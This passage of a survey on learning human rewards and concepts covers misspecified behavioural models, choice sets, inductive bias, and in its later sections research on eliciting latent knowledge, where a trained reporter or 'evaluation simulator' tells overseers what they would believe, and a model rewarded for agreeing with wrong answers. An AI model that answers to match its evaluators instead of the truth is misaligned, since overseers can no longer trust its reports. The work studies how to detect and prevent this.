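One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house and must call or fold. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will win because the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think he will win because he seems confident. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the two goals are exact opposites in this hand. Knowing whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner would help, but to learn this from her brain,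 an observer would have to make another assumption about which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob.

### How wrong the model may be

Most learners rely on a strong normative assumption, that people act optimally or are Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate work out how far real behaviour can depart from these models before the learned reward is no longer guaranteed to give the correct optimal policies, or the correct ranking of all policies. They again assume that the learner has unlimited data.

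| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the entropy bonus |

A wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the reward. Suppose the person's true reliability is $\beta$ and the learner assumes $\hat\beta$. The learner will choose values $\hat Q$ that match the observed frequencies:

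$$\hat\beta\,[\hat Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,b)] = \beta\,[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)].$$

All the differences in value change by the same factor, $\beta/\hat\beta$. If the person has $\beta = 1$ and the learner assumes $\hat\beta = 2$, every difference is halved and the ranking stays the same.

The Boltzmann model also finds the best policies for many people who aren't Boltzmann-rational, as long as the action they take most often in each state is the best one. Even a maximum-entropy demonstrator can fail this condition. For example, a traveller might usually take the direct train because they could miss a connection. A Boltzmann learner would wrongly conclude that the direct train is the best route even for someone who never misses connections.

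A learner that uses the optimality model treats every action it observes as one of the best available, so it cannot recognise when the person makes a mistake.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.6 can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 one step later. Waiting is worth $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$ to them, so they usually take the 1. A learner that is given the immediate reward of 1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will match the value of waiting by solving $0.9x = 0.9$, and so infer a later reward of $x = 1$. If it then plans with a factor of 0.9, it takes the immediate reward, although waiting is worth $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$ at that factor.

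By planning with a factor of 0.9, the learner also makes the normative assumption that the person's impatience is a mistake to correct. The person may instead care less about the future, and their choices would look the same in both cases.

### When small errors stay small

Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward a person might have. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model of the person leads to a nearly correct reward. They describe the reward by a list of numbers $\theta$, such as feature weights, and measure the reward's error by the squared distance between the learned and true lists. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted action probabilities match the person's and grows as the two differ more.

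Hong and colleagues first show that a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the learned reward when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, but whose demonstrations lead the learner to infer a reward with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person strongly favors the exact angles in the demonstrations. Those angles make up such a tiny part of the range that favoring them barely affects the overall probabilities, but they are all the learner observes.

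However, this person would almost never produce those demonstrations. Each recorded angle is the most likely angle, but the favoured range around it is so narrow that the person would usually steer outside it. Hong and colleagues therefore consider the case unlikely in practice.

Their second result is a guarantee that holds when the action probabilities are *strongly log-concave* in $\theta$. Roughly, this means that the fit to the data has a single peak and falls away at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature $c > 0$. The average squared error in the reward is then at most $2/c$ times the average KL divergence.

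With unlimited data, the reason is short. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions. The learner picks the $\tilde\theta$ that makes this largest. If the true reward is $\theta^*$, the curvature condition gives

$$\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \ell(\tilde\theta) - \ell(\theta^*).$$

No model can predict the actions better on average than their true probabilities do. If $\ell^*$ is the average log-probability under the person's actual policy, then $\ell(\tilde\theta) \le \ell^*$, and so

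$$\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \ell^* - \ell(\theta^*).$$

The right-hand side is the average KL divergence between the person's policy and the policy the model predicts given the true reward. A more accurate model therefore gives a smaller upper bound on the error.

The curvature condition rules out underdetermination. If potential shaping, for example, turns one allowed reward into another that predicts the same behaviour, both fit equally well and the fit can't have a single peak. Hong and colleagues explicitly assume a unique true reward so that they can study misspecification separately. A learner that considers every possible reward doesn't meet the condition, but one that only estimates a few weights might.

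Even with a unique reward, the curvature condition can fail in ordinary cases. It roughly requires that an action which becomes less attractive as $\theta$ grows doesn't become attractive again at larger values of $\theta$. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best action when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 and again between 6 and 10.

The two papers also measure errors differently. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ values one of two actions 0.001 more than the other, and so takes it 50.025% of the time. A bias that lowered this to 49.975% would make the learner infer the opposite preference. By Hong and colleagues' measure this is a tiny error, because 0.001 and −0.001 are almost the same number. By Skalse and Abate's measure it is the largest possible error, because they ignore the overall size of a reward and compare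 only how it ranks policies. They prove that none of the three usual models is robust to small perturbations of behaviour under this measure.

The first measure seems more sensible when the learner will act in the same environment, where confusing two almost equal actions does the person very little harm. It is less reassuring if the environment changes. Hong and colleagues accept that in some environments a small disagreement about rewards leads to a large loss, so they give no limit on the loss itself.

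The limits can also be too loose to use. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most

$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ are the assumed and actual discount factors. Their grid experiments have five actions and a largest reward of 3. With discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives 500. The unknown reward in those experiments lies between 1 and 4, so the squared error can't exceed 9 anyway, and the guarantee adds nothing unless $c$ is above about 111. It does prove that the error disappears as the two discount factors approach each other.

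The experiments were more encouraging than the formula. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated the chance of slipping, and the error in the learned reward rose smoothly with the error in the learner's model of them. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the researchers changed its model from near-optimal play towards how these people played. But the learner had to find only one number, the pad's horizontal position, so several candidates were unlikely to fit the same play.

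### Models from psychology

A learner can reduce misspecification by building a known bias into its behavioural model. One example is discounting, which psychologists have studied in detail. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a typical finding. People offered \$100 in 30 days or \$110 in 31 days usually choose the \$110. Thirty days later, some of them would rather take the \$100 immediately than wait a day for the \$110.

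No constant discount factor produces this reversal. With a daily factor of $\gamma$, waiting is better whenever $110\gamma > 100$, however far away the two payments are. Hyperbolic discounting instead divides a payment by $1 + kD$, where $D$ is the delay in days. With $k = 0.2$, the distant payments are worth

$$\frac{100}{1 + 0.2 \times 30} \approx 14.3 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{110}{1 + 0.2 \times 31} \approx 15.3,$$

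so the person prefers to wait. When the first payment is due, the values are 100 and $110/1.2 \approx 91.7$, so the person takes the money.

The learner must also decide whether the person expects to change their mind. A *naive* planner doesn't, so on the way to a large reward they pass close to a small one and give in to it. A *sophisticated* planner expects the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. A learner that assumes ordinary discounting might infer that the naive planner doesn't care much about the large reward, or that the sophisticated one dislikes the small reward.

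Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much it matters to model a person's bias correctly. They used simulated people, because nobody can choose a real person's biases or check what that person wants. Each simulated person had one of eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated sense of control. The main tests used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each, and 64 possible rewards.

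When the learner knew the person's bias exactly, irrational people often taught it more than rational ones did. Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality were more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which losses count for more than gains.

A driving simulation shows how this can happen. There were four possible rewards, so a learner with no data would give the true one a probability of 25%. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, and the learner's average probability for the true reward stayed at 25%. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead also merged normally in most cases, but they left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The average rose to 50%. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the scores that Chan and colleagues report.)

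The results were much worse when the learner wrongly assumed that the person was Boltzmann-rational. This effect was far larger than the differences between the biases, and the learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. The Boltzmann learner infers that the small reward is almost as good as the large one.

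An approximate model was often enough. If the learner assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it usually still did better than with the Boltzmann model. The same was true when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, gradually discounting later rewards and ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps. This fits Hong and colleagues' account better than the strictest reading of Skalse and Abate's theorems. But in the main tests, the learners chose from a short list that included the true reward, which made their task much easier.

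### Options the person did not have

A behavioural model also includes an assumption about what else the person could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan made this explicit in 2020 with a framework called *reward-rational choice*. It treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set $C$ of options. A demonstration is a choice among possible paths, a comparison is a choice between two, and pressing an emergency stop is a choice among possible moments to stop. If option $c$ has reward $r(c)$, the person chooses it with probability

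$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens if the learner is wrong about the set of options the person chose from. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, an expensive one with flashy packaging and a cheaper one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both will infer that they like bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the robot knew that the set contained only the flashy pack, the formula would give the purchase a probability of 1 under every possible reward, and the robot would correctly learn nothing from it.

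Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrations on four grids that contained patches of lava. They gave the person and the robot different sets of possible paths, with 24 trials for each type of mismatch. The table gives the regret compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so a negative number means the mismatch happened to help.

| Who had the best path | The robot's set compared with the person's | Mean regret |
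|---|---|---|
| Both | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Both | Larger | −0.04 |
| Both | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's set | Larger | 0.228 |
| Only the robot's set | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so most mistakes did no harm. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad trials, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In these trials, the person chose the better of two poor paths, but their choice was the worst path in the robot's set. The robot took the person to have rejected many short, safe paths, so it inferred that they liked long paths through lava.

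Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should therefore assume too many options rather than too few. If its set includes everything the person could have done, and the person had a real choice, then what they chose can't be the worst option in the set. This limits the damage but doesn't always prevent it. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the square marked "goal", as people might if they took the word to mean the end of the task. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Although the robot's set was the larger one, it still had a regret of 0.666.

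### How reliable the person is

The formula for reward-rational choice also needs a value for $\beta$. Many researchers set it to 1 or use the same value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues estimated $\beta$ separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They first gave each simulated person a few tasks with known rewards and found the $\beta$ that best explained that person's feedback. They then used this value to learn an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback.

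The fitted value gave much better results than the default when the person was very unreliable. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong noise level is harmless, because the theorem assumes unlimited data from one source and a learner that can scale the reward freely. With five pieces of feedback, a learner that overestimates $\beta$ gives too much weight to each mistake. Suppose the person picks an option worth 2 less than the best one. Under the true reward, the learner gives this choice a probability of at most $e^{-2\hat\beta}$. That is about 14% if $\hat\beta = 1$, but only 0.005% if $\hat\beta = 5$, so a single mistake could almost eliminate the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing a low $\beta$ when its value is uncertain.

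Using one value of $\beta$ for several kinds of feedback can also put their estimates on different scales. In one simulation, $\beta$ was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. If the learner assumes 1 for both, a true difference of 1 looks like 0.1 in the demonstrations and 10 in the comparisons, and no single rescaling can correct both.

Fitting $\beta$ also reduced regret for some people who weren't Boltzmann-rational, namely short-sighted people and those who attended only to the most intense moments. It made no difference for optimists, because no amount of random noise, under any reward, produced behaviour like that of strong optimists. A learner that knew the exact bias often did much better than one with a fitted $\beta$.

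A small study with seven people gave similar results. The researchers made demonstrations difficult by having the controls slip, while comparisons stayed easy. The fitted value improved learning from demonstrations and did not worsen learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

### Learning the model from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't exclude the reversed planner and reward, so they also assumed either that the learner knows the true reward for some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal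 planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

The experiments tested both methods on random 14-by-14 grids, with 8,000 demonstrations from each kind of simulated person. There were six kinds, one optimal and five biased, each with and without random noise. Each method's score was the percentage of the available reward that an agent obtained by planning with the reward function it had learned.

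| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned after starting from optimal behaviour | 86.4% |
| Planner learned with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem occurring in practice. The network could fit the demonstrations, but the rewards it learned were almost useless when it didn't start near optimal behaviour.

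Shah and colleagues were cautious about the successes, because a neural network is only an approximate planner. When the person was optimal, a learner using an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, compared with about 86 or 87% for the learned planners. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. In their appendix, however, the same exact algorithm averaged 71.9% across all the simulated people, well below both learned planners. An approximate planner that can adapt therefore seems better when nobody knows which bias to expect, although an exact planner is better if it describes the person correctly.

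Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner and train a network on pairs of behaviour and true reward to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task. For example, if people always point to the left of what they want, the network can learn that what they want is to the right of where they point.

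With enough data, the network's answer provably approaches the average of the rewards that could have led to the behaviour, weighted by their probabilities. Acting on this answer is the best anyone could do after seeing only the same behaviour. The proof requires the network to be flexible enough and the training examples to come from the same distribution of people and tasks as the later ones. If two opposite rewards lead to the same behaviour, the network will still return their average.

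In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, and the only clue was a set of gestures towards the goal. The method scored 0.82, where 1 would mean that the object was at the goal the whole time. An agent trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and three standard imitation methods scored about zero. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the imitation methods had no examples with known rewards, while the method had 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 gestures and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards.

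An easier task, moving the hand to a goal, needed less data. The simulated person circled a point that was always in the wrong place. With 80 training tasks, the method scored 0.79 when each task had 1,000 labelled states and 0.50 when each had 100. The choice of states also mattered, because if they left out places that the robot might later explore, the network could mistakenly give those places high rewards, and the robot would go there.

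### What behaviour alone cannot supply

Each of these choices depends on information that isn't in the person's behaviour.

| Choice | What the learner needs from elsewhere | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed model, such as Boltzmann rationality | Reason to think that mistakes are mostly random, and the person's discount factor and beliefs about the dynamics | It treats a regular mistake as a preference |
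| A fixed model with a fitted noise level | Feedback on a few tasks with known rewards | The bias doesn't resemble noise, as with optimism |
| A model from psychology | The kind of bias, and a judgement that it is a bias and not a preference | The person has a different bias |
| A learned planner | Known rewards for some tasks or near-optimal behaviour, and the same way of planning in each task | The planner is too approximate |
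| A direct map from behaviour to reward | Many examples with known rewards, from similar people and tasks | The people or states are unfamiliar |

Three of the five choices can use tasks with known rewards, but it isn't obvious where such tasks would come from. Researchers can assign a goal, such as reaching a marked square, and assume that people pursue it. Ghosal and colleagues did this, but they point out that it may be difficult to get people to act on an assigned reward as if it were their own. For goals that people already have, Schwarzer and colleagues suggest asking others to label them or estimating them from speech and facial expressions. But labels, speech and expressions are also human behaviour, so the learner would need a behavioural model to interpret them.

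Assigned goals probably work best for simple tasks, where there is little doubt about what the person is trying to do. The learner must then assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own, more complicated goals. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, because people may use different rules of thumb, and so have different biases, in different kinds of tasks.

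## Working out what correct labels leave open

A label needs less interpretation than a demonstration. Someone who labels a photograph "tank" is answering a question about that photograph, so the learner doesn't have to guess how far ahead they plan or which options they overlooked. But even if every label is correct, more than one concept can fit, and counting those concepts shows how little the labels alone narrow the choice.

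### Counting the concepts that fit

Lin, in *Feasibility of Learning*, gives a small example. Three yes-or-no features describe eight possible objects, and the teacher labels five of them. Each of the other three could be in the concept or out of it, so $2^3 = 8$ concepts fit every label:

| Unlabelled object | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | in | in | in | in | out | out | out | out |
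| Second | in | in | out | out | in | in | out | out |
| Third | in | out | in | out | in | out | in | out |

Each unlabelled object is in exactly four of the eight candidates, so a vote among them always ends in a tie.

The tie would also occur with more objects, and *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, explains why. Reversing a candidate's classification of one unlabelled object produces another concept that agrees with every label, so the candidates form pairs that disagree about that object. A sixth label would cut the eight candidates to four, but those four would split evenly on each of the last two objects. The learner can narrow the candidates to one only when every object is labelled, which leaves nothing to predict.

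So the learner needs an inductive bias. In Mitchell's example, a learner predicts on which days a person will enjoy a sport. Six features, such as the sky and the wind, distinguish 96 kinds of day, which makes $2^{96}$ possible concepts, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$. A learner that considers only combinations like "sunny and warm" has 973 concepts to choose from. After four labelled days, six of these fit, and all six agree about some days that nobody has labelled. This restriction risks misspecification. If the person enjoys days that are sunny or cloudy, three correct labels can rule out all 973 concepts.

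A limited set of candidates also makes tests more informative. Suppose a learner considers $M$ rules and gets labels for $N$ cases drawn at random. Lin shows that the probability that any rule's error rate on those cases differs from its true error rate by more than $\epsilon$ is at most

$$2M e^{-2\epsilon^2 N}.$$

With 1,000 rules, 530 labels make it at least 95% likely that every measured error rate is within 10 percentage points of the true one. But the true rate applies only to new cases from the same source as the labelled ones, so the bound wouldn't have helped the researchers in the tank story.

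The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about colours, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they predict different colours for the first emerald examined after the date. Rejecting "grue" because its definition mentions a date doesn't work, since a person who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". Goodman's answer was that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. This describes an inductive bias that people have, without trying to prove that the bias is right.

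The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, extend the count to learning algorithms. If every way of labelling the unseen objects is equally likely, every algorithm has an average error of one half on them, even one that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that this premise amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They keep the weaker claim that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems mostly produce simple data and that neural networks are biased towards simple data even before training. If so, Lin's eight candidates won't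 usually be equally plausible, and choosing the simplest will often work.

### A rival that fits every label

A preference for simple concepts may be enough to rule out "grue" as a description of emeralds, but it helps less when the rival concept is about as natural as the intended one. For example, a person who labels cases wants the machine to learn what is true, but every label is also an example of what that person would say. If all the labels are correct, they fit both concepts.

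Another label from the same person can't be evidence against "what the labeller would say". A correct label fits both that concept and the intended one, while a mistaken label fits only "what the labeller would say" and so counts against the intended concept.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, posed this as a problem for AI safety. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond by operating the machinery in a building called the SmartVault. Part of the system, the *predictor*, works out what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video would also look good if the actions swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering. Christiano and colleagues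 want to be able to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

They propose to train a *reporter*, an extra component that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. The training questions come from situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly:

- The *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond's position and puts it into human terms.
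- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers throughout training, so nothing in the data favors one over the other. After a theft that no person could detect from the video, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

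Better labellers help only up to a point. One person could operate the vault and try to fool another, then label the result knowing what actually happened. That would rule out a reporter that simulates the person being fooled, but not one that simulates a more careful observer, who checks the video for every trick a person could think of. If the labellers get help from AI assistants, the rival reporter is one that gives the answers people would reach with that help. Each improvement leaves fewer cases that the rival gets wrong, but some rival remains as long as the predictor can use facts that the labellers can't discover.

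Christiano and colleagues' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, then offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Most explored approaches its researchers had already considered.

### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into a theorem. Their main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The developers reward it for correct answers about the measurements. They also want to ask it whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded.

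A variable is *latent* for someone who doesn't observe it directly when making a decision. Sunshine is latent for both the developers and the reporter, although the reporter may be able to infer it from its effect on the measurements. The relevant variables in this problem are those latent for the person asking, who can't check the answer against the true value. Sharing all the data doesn't necessarily help, because a person may receive the same laser scans as a drone and be unable to interpret them, while the drone can identify the shapes in front of it.

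An agent is *robustly capable* if its policy is optimal under every change in conditions. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero, and the reporter earns its reward for being right about the actual wind. A robustly capable reporter that learns of the fault will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. An agent can also be robustly capable within a limited range of conditions, such as those in training.

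An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the agent itself considers most likely. A referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the two coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a promising way to train honest agents.

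*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an agent reliably achieves the training objective in the training conditions, but in new conditions competently pursues a different objective and does very badly on the original one. An agent that merely becomes confused in new conditions doesn't count, because the definition requires it to stay capable.

The theorem has four premises:

1. The reward depends on whether the agent's answer matches an evaluator's best guess.
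2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training conditions.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes in some other conditions.
4. The training is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents. As far as the developers know, it could produce any agent that performs optimally in training.

Training may therefore produce an *evaluation simulator*, an agent that gives the answers the evaluator would give, instead of an honest agent.

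Suppose the weather developers' only way to tell whether a day was sunny is to check whether it was warm and dry. This rule is always right in the training country. In a hotter country, some warm, dry days are overcast, and the reporter can recognise them from the wind speed.

| Day | Was it sunny? | Developers' verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training country, warm and dry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
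| Training country, cold and wet | No | No | No | No |
| Hotter country, warm, dry and overcast | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Let the reward function $U$ give 1 for the answer that the evidence makes most likely, and let $\tilde U$ give 1 for the answer that matches the developers' verdict. In the training country these answers are always the same, so the two reward functions have the same optimal policies there. An agent that is optimal under $\tilde U$ everywhere is therefore also optimal under $U$ in training, and by the fourth premise, training may produce it. On the overcast day in the hotter country, this agent still skillfully predicts the developers' verdict and answers "sunny", which scores 1 under $\tilde U$ but 0 under $U$.

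Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the agent's best guess about the verdict can still be the truth.

Rewarding accurate answers may not be enough to make an agent report honestly. Statisticians have designed payment schemes that lead human forecasters to report honestly because doing so maximises their payment, but these schemes assume that the forecaster already wants the payment. Training shapes what an agent wants, and after training the agent must answer questions without being rewarded.

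### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that training can produce a simulator, but the same training may also produce an honest agent. The proof doesn't show which is more likely, so only experiments can show how often each occurs. The theorem also doesn't bound how often the simulator will be wrong. The definition of goal misgeneralisation requires "very suboptimal" behaviour, but Friedl and colleagues don't quantify this.

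The proof relies mostly on the fourth premise, that training could produce any agent that performs optimally. Given this premise, the proof only has to show that the simulator performs optimally, which follows almost immediately if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as ruling out any certain route to honesty that uses feedback on behaviour alone. This summary is slightly too broad, because a learner could receive feedback only on its behaviour and still have an inductive bias towards honest answers. If the developers knew about this bias, the training would no longer be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply.

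The other simplifications mostly favour the developers. For example, the theorem assumes that the agent describes the world with the same variables as they do. If the agent had no concept that matched "sunshine", it would be hard even to define an honest answer. There seems to be no published reply to the theorem yet.

Christiano and colleagues had already looked for a suitable inductive bias. They considered penalising complicated reporters, since a human simulator must contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while a direct translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor. But the translator gets more complicated as the predictor does. If the predictor represents a room as a vast number of atoms, counting the people in it might take a more complicated program than simulating an observer. They were more hopeful about penalising computing time, because the translator can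 reuse what the predictor has already computed. They found ways this might fail too, but couldn't rule out that a well-chosen set of training questions would make it work. Researchers can also measure which rules a learner tends to adopt, instead of trying to deduce them.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to use what a language model has already learned about evaluators. Their model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Each training prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and agreeing with a wrong answer earned more reward when the evaluator was easier to sway. After training, they tested the model with an evaluator described as impossible to sway, a description that never appeared in training. It accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model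 trained without the descriptions.

This suggests that feedback on behaviour can sometimes produce better answers than the feedback rewards. However, three of the nine training runs failed, although they differed from the others only in their random seeds. The test was also easier than the weather reporter's problem. For half the range of evaluators in training, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it, so the model only had to extend a trend. There may be no such trend for questions that none of the developers' evaluators can answer.

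Training could also use the agent's internal states. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it defines an agent only by the policy it follows in each set of conditions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments on "quirky" language models in which a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. A direct translator would need to do the same.

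It is hard to be sure what a probe has found, though. One method looks for knowledge without labels by searching for logically consistent internal signals. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) notes that later researchers questioned whether such methods find knowledge or just the most prominent feature. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, in the usual experiment, ten simple features of the visible answer did at least as well as probes. In the paper's stricter test, a model judged where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid, and the proposed answers contained no clues of their own. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's output 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On long paths, which the model couldn't follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54.

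So some models do seem to hold information that their answers don't reveal. But a probe trained on human labels also learns from examples, and a capable model may represent both what is true and what a person would say. If the labels are correct wherever people can check, both representations fit them. To distinguish the two, developers would still need some cases where the usual labeller is wrong and someone else knows the answer.

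## Finding out which rule the learner prefers

Developers can measure a learner's inductive bias by giving it examples that fit two rules equally well, then testing it on distinguishing cases, where the rules give different answers.

### Testing where two rules disagree

Psychologists have long used this kind of test on young children. A child hears a new noun for an unfamiliar object, and the noun could apply to things of the same shape, size or texture. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) describes an experiment by Landau and colleagues in which two- and three-year-olds extended the noun to things of the same shape. Children seem to learn at least part of this *shape bias*. In a later study, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for categories defined by shape, and then began to sort new objects by shape too.

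*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) describes the same kind of test on two versions of the language model GPT-3. The model learned *in context*, meaning that the examples were in its prompt and its weights didn't change. In one test, the prompt contained eight positive film reviews labelled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or topic. The model then labelled new reviews for which the two rules disagree, such as positive reviews of restaurants.

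The share of a learner's answers that match a rule measures how strongly the learner prefers that rule. With only two possible labels, the shares for the two rules add up to 1. A share near 0.5 means that the learner prefers neither rule, although a learner that guesses or follows a third rule would score about the same.

The original GPT-3 and a version trained to follow instructions both strongly preferred sentiment to alternatives such as the length of the review. On tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the original version tended to use shallow clues, such as whether the sentences shared words, while the instruction-trained version used the meaning. Neither had a clear preference between whether a comment was toxic and, for example, which religion it mentioned.

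A strong bias is useful if it matches the task, since sixteen examples are then plenty. Otherwise the person has to correct it. Si and colleagues tried several ways to make a model follow an alternative feature, such as length or punctuation. Without correction, the instruction-trained model did so in 30.5% of test cases on average. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words that named the feature raised this to 54.9%, a written instruction to 54.7%, and examples that only the alternative feature could explain to 51.6%. Adding an explanation to each example worked best, at 64.3%, but the model still failed to follow the feature about a third of the time.

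An earlier study, *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), gave people and models the same ambiguous examples. In its benchmark, AmbiBench, every sentence has two features that could determine its label, such as whether it contains a proper noun and whether it is negated. After two labelled examples that fit both rules, people scored 100% when the intended feature was negation, although nothing had told them to look for it. The models showed no such preference for negation.

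Tamkin and colleagues then increased the number of examples to twenty. If the two features vary independently, each sentence after the first has an even chance of separating the rules, so both rules still fit after five sentences only one time in sixteen. An ideal learner would guess until the rules separated and then make no mistakes. The best model, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, did better than the human participants, but every model fell well short of the ideal. The participants were online workers who received minimal instructions and saw only one series of sentences each, so some of their errors may have come from confusion about the task.

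### The size principle

A learner may also prefer one rule because of how many cases it covers. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum's 1999 *number game* is a simple way to study this. A person sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept and judges which other numbers do too.

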